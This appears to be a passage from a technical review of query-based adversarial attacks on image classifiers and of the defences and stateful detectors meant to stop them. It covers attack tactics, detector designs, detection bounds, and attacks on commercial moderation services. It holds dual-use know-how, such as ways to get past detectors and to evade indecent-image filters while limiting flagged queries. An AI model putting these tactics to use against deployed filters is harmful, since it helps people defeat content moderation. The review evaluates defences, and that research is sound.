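At 10,000 queries, Dashtbani and colleagues report an attack success rate of 60% against this logit scaling on 1,000 images and 69% on the full test set of 10,000. Sampling error is too small to explain that gap. Differences of ten points between separate experiments may therefore be weak evidence about the defences.

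The choice of images probably isn't the main cause. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class in each set, and got nearly the same overall success rates and query counts each time, even though results for individual images varied a great deal.

### What average query counts leave out

Average query counts usually include only successful attacks, so they can fall when a defence gets stronger. In the CIFAR-10 test by Javeri and colleagues, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's average from 112 queries to 11, because the attack still succeeded on the easy images and the harder ones dropped out of the average.

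To study what makes a picture hard to attack, Zheng and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures by the number of queries each attack needed. No attack succeeded on some of them, and others took nearly the whole query budget. In plots of the decision boundaries, these hard pictures lay far from any boundary, while the easy ones lay close to several.

A better measure divides all the queries by the number of successes, including the queries spent on failures. If s is the success rate and every failed attack uses the full budget Q:

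queries per success = [s × average over successes + (1 − s) × Q] / s

| Attack and defence | Q | Success rate | Average over successes | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no defence | 1,000 | 99% | 112 | 119 |
| Square Attack, Gradient Confusion | 1,000 | 31% | 11 | 2,270 |
| Square Attack, AAA sine | 10,000 | 46% | 115 | 11,900 |
| Square Attack with reversal, AAA sine | 10,000 | 81% | 2,946 | 5,230 |

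In the last two rows, from Dashtbani and colleagues, the usual average misleads in the opposite direction. Adding reversal, a tactic designed for AAA, multiplies that average by 26, which makes the attack look much worse. When failures are counted, however, reversal more than halves the number of queries per success.

Zheng and colleagues compare networks by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. This measure is still misleading if the average leaves out failed attacks. Gradient Confusion would then score 36 and the undefended network 113, so the defended network would seem easier to attack.

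The corrected figure assumes the attacker wants to alter particular pictures and keeps trying. An attacker who is content with any picture can give up early and move on to the next, so the defence protects a large collection much less well than it protects a chosen picture. With an average of 11 queries per success, at most 11% of the successes under Gradient Confusion can have taken more than 100 queries. An attacker who stopped at 100 queries per picture would therefore need fewer than 300 queries per success.

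### Averaging repeated answers

Dashtbani and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by averaging a randomised defence's outputs over repeated queries. They first allowed Square Attack 1,000 steps, so averaging ten outputs per step took up to 10,000 queries. Averaging raised the attack's success rate from 57% to 83% against input noise of 0.01, and from 40% to 55% against logit scaling by a random factor between 0.5 and 10.

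These gains reflect both averaging and ten times as many queries. The table compares them with the same group's results for an ordinary attack with 10,000 queries and for attacks with more repeats.

| Defence | One answer, 1,000 queries | Ten answers, 10,000 queries | One answer, 10,000 queries | 25 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 57% | 83% | 90% | 97% | 84% |
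| Input noise, 0.02 | 57% | 74% | 79% | 95% | 85% |
| Noise in the features | 59% | 72% | 71% | 85% | 84% |
| Noise on raw outputs | 57% | 70% | 66% | 87% | 84% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 55% | 60% | 62% | 74% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 43% | 43% | 76% | 73% |

Averaging ten answers per step does no better overall than spending the same 10,000 queries on an ordinary search, but averaging 25 or more does better against nearly every defence. The general limit of 10,000 queries presumably applies to the last two columns as well, so averaging 100 answers would allow only about 100 steps. That would explain why success against input noise falls back from 97% to 84%.

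Averaging removes most of the benefit of the wider scaling range. Against an ordinary attack, that range cut success from 60% to 43%, but when the attacker averages 100 answers, success is nearly the same for the two ranges, at 73% and 74%. Scaling never changes the order of the labels, so when only two labels matter, the average returned margin always rises and falls with the true one. In the earlier example, where an attacker lowered the correct label's probability from 80% to 70%, a single comparison was right 71% of the time with multipliers between 0.5 and 10. Averaging 25 answers raises that to about 90%. Averaging also reduces the chance of the unusually low scores that stall an ordinary random search.

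Qin and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, fixing the total at 10,000 queries no matter how often the attacker repeated each one. The table gives attack success rates against a defence that adds input noise of 0.02. ECO is another search-based attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, one answer | CIFAR-10, ten answers | ImageNet, one answer | ImageNet, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 70% | 88% | 65% | 83% |
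| SignHunter | 63% | 81% | 47% | 57% |
| SimBA | 35% | 60% | 11% | 13% |
| Bandit | 30% | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| NES | 52% | 56% | 24% | 22% |
| ECO | 28% | 21% | 33% | 31% |

Averaging even ten answers helps Square Attack a lot. This conflicts with the first test by Dashtbani and colleagues, but that test had unusually low success rates with a single answer, so its attack may have been weaker. The fixed-budget results are more reliable.

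NES gains little on CIFAR-10 and loses slightly on ImageNet. It already averages over many random directions, so repeating a direction probably helps less than trying a new one. When the budget was raised to 100,000 queries, ten answers did help NES, increasing its success rate from 52% to 66% on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 31% on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, averaging repeated answers cut the share of images that survived Square Attack under Qin and colleagues' defence from 35% to 17%, with no increase in the budget. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect, which is generous to the defence. They are right that each extra repeat helps the attacker less, since most of the gain came from the first five answers.

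### Reversing the search

Averaging does not help against a defence that follows a fixed rule, so the attacker has to exploit the rule instead. Against the linear version of AAA, the attacker only has to look for higher scores. Fu and colleagues report that the inventors of AAA learned of this weakness from a reviewer and designed the sine version in response.

Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. each devised an attack on the sine version that reverses the search direction whenever progress stops. Where the returned margin is misleading, the reversed search moves the image along the curve to the next stretch where the margin is not misleading, and the attacker can then reverse direction again.

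In the CIFAR-10 test by Dashtbani and colleagues, changing the search direction after repeated failures raised the attack's success rate against AAA's sine version from 46% to 81% within 10,000 queries. Changing direction after half as many failures raised it to 75%. AAA kept almost all its clean accuracy and stopped more than half of the ordinary attacks, but most of that protection depended on the attacker always searching in the same direction.

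Fu and colleagues tested reversal on ImageNet, along with two other tactics in which the attacker sometimes accepts a change that worsens the returned score. One accepts such changes half the time. The other, called annealing, accepts them often at first and less often later. The table gives WideResNet-50's robust accuracy after up to 2,500 queries of Square Attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Reversal | Accepting worse scores half the time | Annealing |
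|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 46% | 56% | 53% | 57% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 53% | 56% | 53% | 56% |
| AAA, sine | 52% | 37% | 56% | 56% |
| AAA, linear | 73% | 22% | 71% | 62% |
| Dashed Line | 72% | 72% | 65% | 61% |

Linear AAA is the best defence in the first column, but with reversal, in the second column, only having no defence is worse. The pattern is the same on the other two networks. On RegNet-Y, for example, linear AAA falls from 80% to 18%. Dashed Line loses at most half a percentage point to reversal on any of the three networks, so it solves the problem that Fu and colleagues designed it for.

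### Dashed Line's worst case

Annealing lowers Dashed Line's accuracy the most, to 61%, and Fu and colleagues treat this figure as its robust accuracy against an attacker who uses the best available strategy. But annealing also leaves the undefended network with 58% accuracy, whereas the ordinary attack leaves it with 2%. An attack this poor at fooling an undefended network can't show that a defence is strong. Under annealing, the defence adds only three percentage points, which is about the sampling error for 1,000 pictures.

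The defended and undefended networks are even closer in a second test, with an ℓ2 bound of 10 and 1,500 queries. Annealing left WideResNet-50 with 70% robust accuracy undefended and 71% with Dashed Line. MaxViT-T kept 82% both with and without the defence. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

The limited query budget helps to explain why annealing is so weak. On Fu and colleagues' schedule, the attacker still accepts a change that worsens the margin by 1 about 84% of the time after 500 steps, and about 45% of the time after 1,000. Much of the 2,500-query budget is therefore spent on something close to a random walk. Fu and colleagues chose settings that favoured the attacker within that budget, but an attacker with more queries could run both a long random phase and a long phase in which it rarely accepts worse changes.

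Reversal is a more informative test because it weakens the attack by only four points on the undefended network, though it does not work on Dashed Line. The 61% is best read as an upper limit on the defence's robustness, since a better-designed attack could lower it.

Such an attack might exploit the rule itself. Dashed Line's upper and lower branches return margins in separate parts of each band, so the rule hides the true margin only while its settings stay secret. Fu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows or estimates these settings. They recommend the fixed version of the defence because, in the random version, repeated queries with the same picture soon reveal both branches. They say this takes five queries per picture when the branches are equally likely, but the correct average is three, the same as for tossing a coin until both sides have come up.

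This comparison may also overstate how well input noise works, because none of the four tactics averages repeated answers. Qin and colleagues had already shown that averaging works well for Square Attack. Dashed Line's lead over noise could therefore be larger than the table shows, if no better attack on Dashed Line exists.

### Informed attacks on Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues tested averaging and reversal against Gradient Confusion on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the transformer ViT-B/16. Averaging succeeded on 24% of images and reversal on 30%, which they report as the worst case. However, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 34% with the same network and defence. An informed attacker can also use the ordinary attack, so the worst case is at least 34%.

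This narrows Gradient Confusion's lead. The highest attack success rate against AAA's sine version was 41%, when attackers used reversal, and against Random Logit Scaling it was at least 36%, when they used averaging. Gradient Confusion is still ahead of AAA, but its two-point advantage over Random Logit Scaling is within the margin of error.

The query budget probably explains why the informed attacks did worse than the ordinary one. Javeri and colleagues limited all their attacks to 1,000 queries and give no separate limit for the two informed attacks. If the same limit applied, an attacker who averaged ten answers at each step had only about 100 steps. Gradient Confusion always gives the same answer to the same picture, so the repeats gave the attacker no new information and wasted nine queries in ten. AAA's answers don't vary either, and averaging succeeded 22% of the time against it,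 compared with 27% for the ordinary attack.

A thousand queries is also very few for reversal. In the test by Dashtbani and colleagues, successful attacks with reversal took an average of 2,946 queries, with a limit of 10,000, so at least a fifth of them must have needed more than 1,000. The 30% for Gradient Confusion and the 41% for AAA might both rise with a larger budget.

Neither tactic was designed for Gradient Confusion. Javeri and colleagues are right that averaging removes random errors but can't correct a fixed bias in direction, though this shows only that averaging is the wrong attack. The measured angles between the true and apparent gradients were all below 90°, so the returned scores still contain some useful information, and the returned labels are correct. An attack designed to exploit either fact would be a more serious test.

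### Adding noise to a robust network

Qin and colleagues also tested whether input noise still helps after adversarial training. They tuned seven attacks to each defence, with up to ten repeats per query. The table shows clean accuracy and the success rate of the most effective attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / highest success rate | ImageNet: clean accuracy / highest success rate |
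|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% / 100% | 74.9% / 100% |
| Noise, 0.02 | 93.6% / 95% | 73.0% / 90% |
| Fine-tuning and noise, 0.05 | 92.4% / 62% | 71.2% / 85% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% / 52% | 61.6% / 84% |
| Adversarial training and noise, 0.05 | 87.4% / 27% | 58.2% / 61% |

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the adversarially trained network nearly halves the highest attack success rate and lowers clean accuracy by about two points. Qin and colleagues describe clean accuracy as maintained. That is roughly fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for ImageNet, where clean accuracy falls by more than three points. The network tolerates noise of 0.05 fairly well because adversarial training has already made it less sensitive to small changes in its input.

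In this table, every reduction in the attack success rate comes with lower clean accuracy. The strongest combination is 9 points less accurate than the undefended network on CIFAR-10 and 17 points less accurate on ImageNet, where the best attack still succeeds on most pictures. More than ten repeats might weaken this defence further, since Dashtbani and colleagues found that attackers could almost completely defeat noise on an ordinary network with 25 answers.

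## Detectors that remember past queries

Every defence described so far handles each query on its own, and informed attackers have weakened most of them. A *stateful detector* records past queries and compares each new one with them. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture should stand out from customers who send unrelated pictures. The detector doesn't alter the classifier, so an accepted query gets its usual label and scores. But the detector also flags some harmless queries from customers, and the company then refuses those queries or bans the accounts that sent them.

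*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains that an attacker's queries resemble each other because each step of the attack is small, and because an attacker who sees only labels must also sample many points around the current image. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries in three attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

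### The parts of a detector

A detector needs a feature extractor, which reduces each picture to a short description, a store of past descriptions, a threshold for how similar two descriptions may be, and a response to queries that exceed it. Short descriptions are necessary because comparing raw pictures is slow. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others. Their detector, Blacklight, works as follows:

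1. Sort each colour value into a bin 50 steps wide on the 255-step scale, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write the values in a row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet). A CIFAR picture has 3,053 such runs.
3. Turn each run into a number with a secret hash function. Identical runs give identical numbers, but a run gets an unrelated number if any of its values changes bin.
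4. Store the top 50 numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Flag the picture if more than 25 of its numbers also appear in the fingerprint of a single earlier picture.

The 50 numbers act like a random sample of the runs, except that similar pictures get nearly the same sample. By Li, Shan and colleagues' formula, two pictures that share 40% of their runs trigger an alarm at most 6% of the time. For pictures that share 60%, the figure is 90%. The detector therefore switches fairly sharply from accepting to flagging as the share of common runs rises.

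*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a different extractor. It blurs the picture slightly, keeps only the hue, sums it in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, and records how each block compares with its neighbours. This makes PIHA less sensitive to changes in single pixels, but it doesn't work on greyscale pictures because they have no hue.

The threshold is the detector's main setting. When Li, Shan and colleagues lowered Blacklight's from 25 matching numbers to 15, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 0.74%. Against attackers with three times the usual distortion bound, the change raised the detection rate from 55% to 70% for HopSkipJump and from 75% to 100% for Boundary Attack, an older label-only method. Each detection rate comes from only 20 attacks.

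How a detector responds to a flagged query matters as much as its detection threshold. The 2019 detector relied on banning accounts and cleared its record after each alarm, so an attacker with many accounts could carry on. Li, Shan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and found that it flagged under 2% of the queries in an attack, and that between 78% and 100% of persistent attacks succeeded. Blacklight refuses each flagged query, whichever account sent it. It flagged at least 96% of the queries in four of the five attacks and 69% in Boundary Attack, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) confirms that adaptive attackers have since evaded Blacklight and PIHA, so these rates apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

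### Comparing refusals with wrong labels

A refused customer gets no label, so we can put detectors on the same scale as other defences by counting refusals as errors. If the detector is equally likely to refuse pictures that the classifier gets right and wrong, then:

ordinary queries answered correctly = clean accuracy × (1 − false positive rate)

If a model has 95% clean accuracy and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, customers get a correct answer 94.9% of the time. Few other defences in this literature reduce accuracy so little. With a false positive rate of 25%, customers get a correct answer only 71% of the time, which is worse than with most of the noise defences.

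A false alarm does much more harm if the service bans the customer's account than if it only refuses the query. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless queries to a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so a service that banned accounts after a single alarm would lose most such customers.

### A ceiling on detection

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove two theorems that limit the detection rate for a given false positive rate. The first concerns a very simple detector, which rounds each of a picture's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if every rounded value matches an earlier query. Each ordinary picture lies near the centre of its own set of bins, and the theorem counts a false positive whenever one rounds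 into a different set. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β, measured in bin widths, to every value. The printed result is:

detection rate ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)]^d × (1 − false positive rate)

A value at the centre of its bin leaves the bin if it moves by more than 0.5, which happens with probability 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β). Raising this to the power d gives the probability that *every* value leaves its bin. But the attacker escapes if just one value does, and the probability of that is 1 − [2Φ(0.5/β) − 1]^d. The ceiling should therefore be:

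detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − [2Φ(0.5/β) − 1]^d) × (1 − false positive rate)

The printed bound is valid because it understates the attacker's chance of escaping, but it is much too loose. The table gives both upper bounds for a CIFAR image (d = 3,072) with a false positive rate near zero.

| Noise β, in bin widths | Printed ceiling | Corrected ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 100% | 91% |
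| 0.15 | 100% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% |

Even with noise 100 bins wide, the printed ceiling is above 99.99%. The corrected ceiling drops sharply over a narrow range. If the bins were as wide as Blacklight's, β = 0.1 would be 5 colour steps and β = 0.15 would be 7.5.

Under the corrected formula, the detector also gains little from accepting more false positives. At β = 0.15, raising the false positive rate from zero to 1% lifts the ceiling only from 7% to 8%. To lift it to 50%, the detector would have to flag 46% of ordinary pictures. The size of the attacker's noise affects the ceiling far more than the false positive rate does. However, the ceiling is this low because every value must match. Blacklight needs only about half of its numbers to match, so it can tolerate some values changing bins.

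### When the general theorem says nothing

The second theorem covers any extractor that roughly preserves distances. If two pictures are a distance r apart, their descriptions must be between K_L × r and K_U × r apart. The detector flags a query if its description is within τ of a stored one. The proof has three steps:

1. The detector can flag a noisy copy only if the noise has length at most τ/K_L.
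2. It always flags two ordinary pictures that are within τ/K_U of each other. If M is the average distance between ordinary pictures, Markov's inequality implies that τ can be at most K_U × M/(1 − false positive rate).
3. Putting this largest τ into the first step gives the ceiling.

detection rate ≤ probability that the noise is no longer than R, where R = (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − false positive rate)

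Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length, close to β√d. For a CIFAR image this is about 55β, so the theorem's upper bound on the detection rate rises from 2% to 98% as R increases from 54β to 57β. For larger R, the bound is close to 100% and barely limits the detection rate.

R is never smaller than M, because K_U/K_L and 1/(1 − false positive rate) are both at least 1, so the theorem is uninformative whenever the attacker's noise is clearly shorter than the average distance between two ordinary pictures. In the ImageNet measurements by Li, Shan and colleagues, attack queries were at least 20 times closer together than ordinary pictures, so the theorem sets no useful limit for those attacks.

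The theorem's weak point is Markov's inequality, which uses only the average distance between pictures. False positives come from the few pairs that are unusually close, and two collections with the same average distance can have very different numbers of such pairs. The theorem also defines a false positive for a single pair, but a real detector compares each query with every stored picture. If unrelated pictures matched once in a million comparisons, a query checked against a million stored pictures would have a 63% chance of a false positive.

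### Tests on up to a million pictures

Hooda and colleagues then measured the trade-off between detection and false positives for Blacklight and PIHA at many thresholds. They counted false positives on a million pictures from ImageNet and a million from TinyImages, the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. PIHA was too slow to run on a million ImageNet pictures, so they ran it on 100,000 and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added Gaussian noise of several strengths to 100 pictures.

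At every noise strength, a higher detection rate came with more false positives, since a looser threshold flags everything a stricter one does and more. Stronger noise also led to more false positives at the same detection rate, and on ImageNet both detectors did badly once the noise's standard deviation rose above 0.01.

ImageNet may be harder for Blacklight because the detector uses runs of 50 values there, and noise is more likely to change a longer run. Noise of 0.01, or about two colour steps, moves a value into a different 50-step bin about 4% of the time. A run of 20 values therefore stays unchanged about 44% of the time, but a run of 50 only about 13%.

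PIHA detected more noisy copies than Blacklight. Hooda and colleagues link this to PIHA's K_U/K_L ratio, which seemed larger in a test on 10,000 pairs of images. But a larger ratio only raises the theorem's upper bound and doesn't mean the detector will come close to it. An extractor that preserved distances perfectly would have the smallest possible ratio and therefore the lowest upper bound.

In the same experiments, stronger noise also made the attacker's estimated gradients less effective at raising the classifier's loss. This fits the bound from Berahas and colleagues, in which larger steps add error from curvature. Hooda and colleagues also offer a theorem for this effect, but it can't be right as stated. With ten random directions and β = 0.01, their estimate has only about 3% of the true gradient's length, yet the theorem implies that the two lengths almost certainly agree to within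 50%.

### Detection rates of newer detectors

Query provenance analysis (QPA), the detector by Li, Zhang and colleagues, looks for groups of related queries instead of single close matches. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, so an attack's queries form one large group while most ordinary queries stay unconnected. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high total similarity, and a small neural network then examines their structure. In tests with HopSkipJump, removing this network raised the average false positive rate from zero to 5.3%.

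Li, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks in streams where 99% of the queries were ordinary. The table shows their results averaged over CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity portraits.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | False positive rate | Queries until first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 67% | 0.08% | 5 |
| PIHA | 77% | 0.17% | 5 |
| QPA | 96% | 0.04% | 20 |

The published average for Blacklight's false positive rate is much higher, at 0.77%, but it includes a test on MNIST in which it flagged 13% of harmless queries. PIHA has no MNIST results, so the comparison is fairer without that dataset. QPA flags the most attack queries and the fewest harmless ones, but it takes about four times as many queries to raise its first alarm.

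The share of queries flagged also depends on when the attack stops. On CIFAR-10, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged 7% of SurFree's queries, while Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that it flagged 99%. In the first study, SurFree needed an average of 167 queries to succeed against an undefended network. In the second, each attack used its full budget of 5,000 queries. This difference probably explains much of the gap, because an attacker who keeps refining a successful picture takes smaller and smaller steps, which are easier to detect. The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who stops after succeeding.

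Park and colleagues' detector, GWAD, measures the angle between successive changes in the queried image. If an attacker sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the u's are random directions of equal length, the changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the u's are nearly at right angles to each other. Because u₂ appears in both changes with opposite signs, the cosine of the angle between them is about −0.5. For NES, which tries each direction forwards and backwards, it is about −0.71. For unrelated photographs, the cosine varies much more. GWAD collects 256 of these cosines and uses a small neural network to classify whether their distribution looks like an attack.

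GWAD detected at least 99.4% of the query sequences from six attacks in its training data and every sequence from two attacks it hadn't been trained on. But it depends on an attacker's queries arriving in succession, and when harmless queries outnumbered them ten to one, its detection rate fell to almost zero. Park and colleagues restored the rate to above 99% by first screening out images that didn't resemble any recent query.

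Ali, Azad and colleagues obtained very different results in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026). They ran an ordinary Square Attack against GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries per image. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.01, GWAD flagged 8.7% of the queries and the attack succeeded on 64% of images. With a bound of 0.05, GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries and the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images. Square Attack was not in GWAD's training data, so GWAD may detect only attacks that resemble those it was trained on.

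QPA flagged 98% of Square Attack's queries on 200 ImageNet pictures, but the attack still succeeded on 32.5% of the pictures. QPA examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same bound of 0.05. Many attacks can therefore finish before QPA raises its first alarm. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker limited to about 20 answers a day would need 333 days to fool the model on one picture, but they base this on an average attack of 6,721 queries. The easiest pictures take only a few queries, so the limit gives them little protection.

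The detector in *AdvQDet* (2024) reacts faster, typically by the third query. It uses a neural network trained to give similar descriptions to a picture and its altered versions. Ali and colleagues found that the standard Square Attack succeeded against this detector on only 4.5% of ImageNet pictures, always with the first query. A detector that looks for repetition can't stop those attacks, because it has no earlier version of the picture to compare it with.

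### False alarms on similar pictures

Harmless pictures can also resemble each other. Park and colleagues measured false positive rates on several kinds of picture:

| Pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from the air | 16.9% | – | 1.3% |
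| Heads in successive film frames | 25.5% | 26.2% | 18.0% |

The detectors refuse almost no harmless queries when the pictures are unrelated photographs, but they would refuse roughly a fifth to a quarter of them when the pictures are film frames. The usual test sets contain varied, shuffled pictures, so they are close to the best case for a detector. A company that classifies video or monitors a fixed scene would need to measure the refusal rate on its own pictures.

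QPA may produce far fewer false positives on video than Blacklight or PIHA. On frames from 100 YouTube videos of faces, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.23% for QPA, 31.7% for Blacklight and 23.7% for PIHA. Blacklight's developers had found a rate of only 1.74% for Blacklight on nearly all of the same collection, after removing identical frames. Those frames made up less than 6% of the collection, so removing them can't explain most of the difference. Blacklight's false positive rate on video remains very uncertain until the difference is explained.

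AdvQDet has a more serious problem with classes that look alike. Ali and colleagues tested it on German traffic signs and counted a false positive when a sign matched a picture of a different kind of sign. These are the rates for two settings of the similarity threshold:

| Sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33% |
| Speed limit 30 | 91% | 32% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 73% |
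| Stop | 16% | 0.5% |

When AdvQDet flags a query, it returns the label it gave to the most similar earlier image instead of refusing to answer. If it wrongly flags a customer's image of an 80 speed limit sign, it may label the sign as a 30, so false alarms directly lower clean accuracy.

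## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers choose the query budget in a laboratory test, but someone attacking a real service has to pay for each query, stay within rate limits and avoid losing their account. Providers rarely publish what attackers send them, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked commercial services, along with a few companies' descriptions of their own systems.

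### Attacks on commercial services

The early attacks were small demonstrations. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tried a label-only attack on two models from the company Clarifai that recognised brands and celebrities, and found them generally harder to fool than ImageNet networks. Ilyas and colleagues made Google's image service label a photograph of skiers as a dog, but don't report how many queries this took. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Bhagoji, He and colleagues fooled Clarifai's detector of indecent images on 20 of 21 pictures. They also made Clarifai's content-moderation model label a picture of drugs and a syringe as safe, using 197 queries.

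Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a very simple defence on their laboratory networks, rounding the returned probabilities to two decimal places. This cut the success rate of their attacks from nearly 100% to at most 28%. They didn't adapt the attacks to the rounding, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

Newer attacks need far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an attack that used 20 substitute models and fooled Google's service on 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested DPAttack, a label-only attack that uses no substitute models, on four services. The table compares it with ADBA, an earlier method, at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The averages cover only successful attacks.

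| Service | ADBA: success / average queries | DPAttack: success / average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% / 105 | 100% / 20 |
| Google | 53% / 28 | 100% / 19 |
| Tencent | 33% / 26 | 75% / 20 |
| Baidu | 65% / 26 | 90% / 20 |

These services look much easier to fool than a laboratory network. On an undefended ResNet-50 with the same bound, DPAttack also reached 100% success, but needed an average of 180 queries. The difference may come from how researchers count a success. Google's service returns a list of overlapping labels, and the 2022 attack succeeded whenever the top one changed. In the example by Ilyas and colleagues, "Dog" scored 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" 87%, so a tiny change could swap the two without misleading anyone. *DP-TRAE* (2025) used a stricter test on Baidu's service, requiring the attack to make the top three categories wrong, and still reported success on 92% of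 50 pictures. That attack started from a substitute model and fooled the service on many pictures before it had finished its queries.

Many attacks on undefended services don't need the thousands of queries that laboratory budgets allow, and rate limits and prices hardly restrict these smaller attacks. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. The 20,000 queries that Zimmer and colleagues allow on CIFAR would take almost 17 hours on the free tier and 33 minutes at the default paid rate. Twenty queries would take a minute on the free tier, and they would cost about five cents at Clarifai's 2018 price.

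Real systems obstruct some attacks because they take colour values in whole steps out of 255, while many laboratory attacks rely on much finer changes. Websites also often compress uploaded pictures. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, made pictures of cats that a network labelled as dogs, then applied JPEG compression. Only 2% of the pictures from SimBA and 15% of those from Square Attack kept their full effect, defined as a fall of less than 0.05 in the score for "dog". The figure for the paper's own attack, which makes smoother changes, was 19%. Compression matters most to an attacker who prepares a picture on one system and uses it on another, because someone who can query the website's own classifier gets answers that already include the effect of compression.

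### What attackers of deployed systems do

None of these experiments shows that criminals use such attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples.

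Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion tricks that have been known for decades.

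The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the experts would never have seen a page that it confidently accepted as harmless. Label-only attacks usually finish close to the decision boundary and might well have appeared in the sample, but a score-based attacker could continue until the detector confidently accepted the page. The data also come from one company in one month. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

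Their title also leaves out a large group of query attacks that don't compute gradients, such as Square Attack or a spammer's repeated rewording of a message until it gets through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly suggests that an attacker might make random changes and keep the best. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last, so the winner may have taken longer in order to save queries, whereas an attacker with cheap queries may prefer to finish sooner.

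Many deployed classifiers are also harder to query than a commercial interface. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including query-based ones. The result combines several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped. Network intrusion detection systems don't give outsiders a way to submit queries, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). Laboratory tests in which every query gets a clean answer therefore overstate the danger to systems like these, though perhaps not to a service that sells predictions.

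### Queries that get an attacker flagged

Suppose someone wants to post indecent pictures on a website that filters them. Every failed attempt is itself an indecent picture, and the website may suspend the account that uploaded it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count these flagged queries separately:

cost of an attack = all queries × cost of a query + flagged queries × cost of a flag

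A flag here means that the filter recognised forbidden content, not that a stateful detector raised an alarm.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. On ImageNet, with the original label treated as forbidden, every label-only attack tested had at least half of its queries flagged. Score-based attacks do worse because they usually start from the original image and keep submitting images that get the forbidden label until they succeed.

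Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that get flagged less often, and tested one on a commercial detector of indecent images with 200 pictures. The ordinary version needed 225 queries to bring the median change down to 32 colour steps, and 172 of them were flagged. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Facebook's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the ordinary attack would use up about 25 accounts and the stealthy one about 12. These are estimates, since the detector they attacked charges the same for every query and nobody lost an account. The changes to the pictures were large enough for people to notice.

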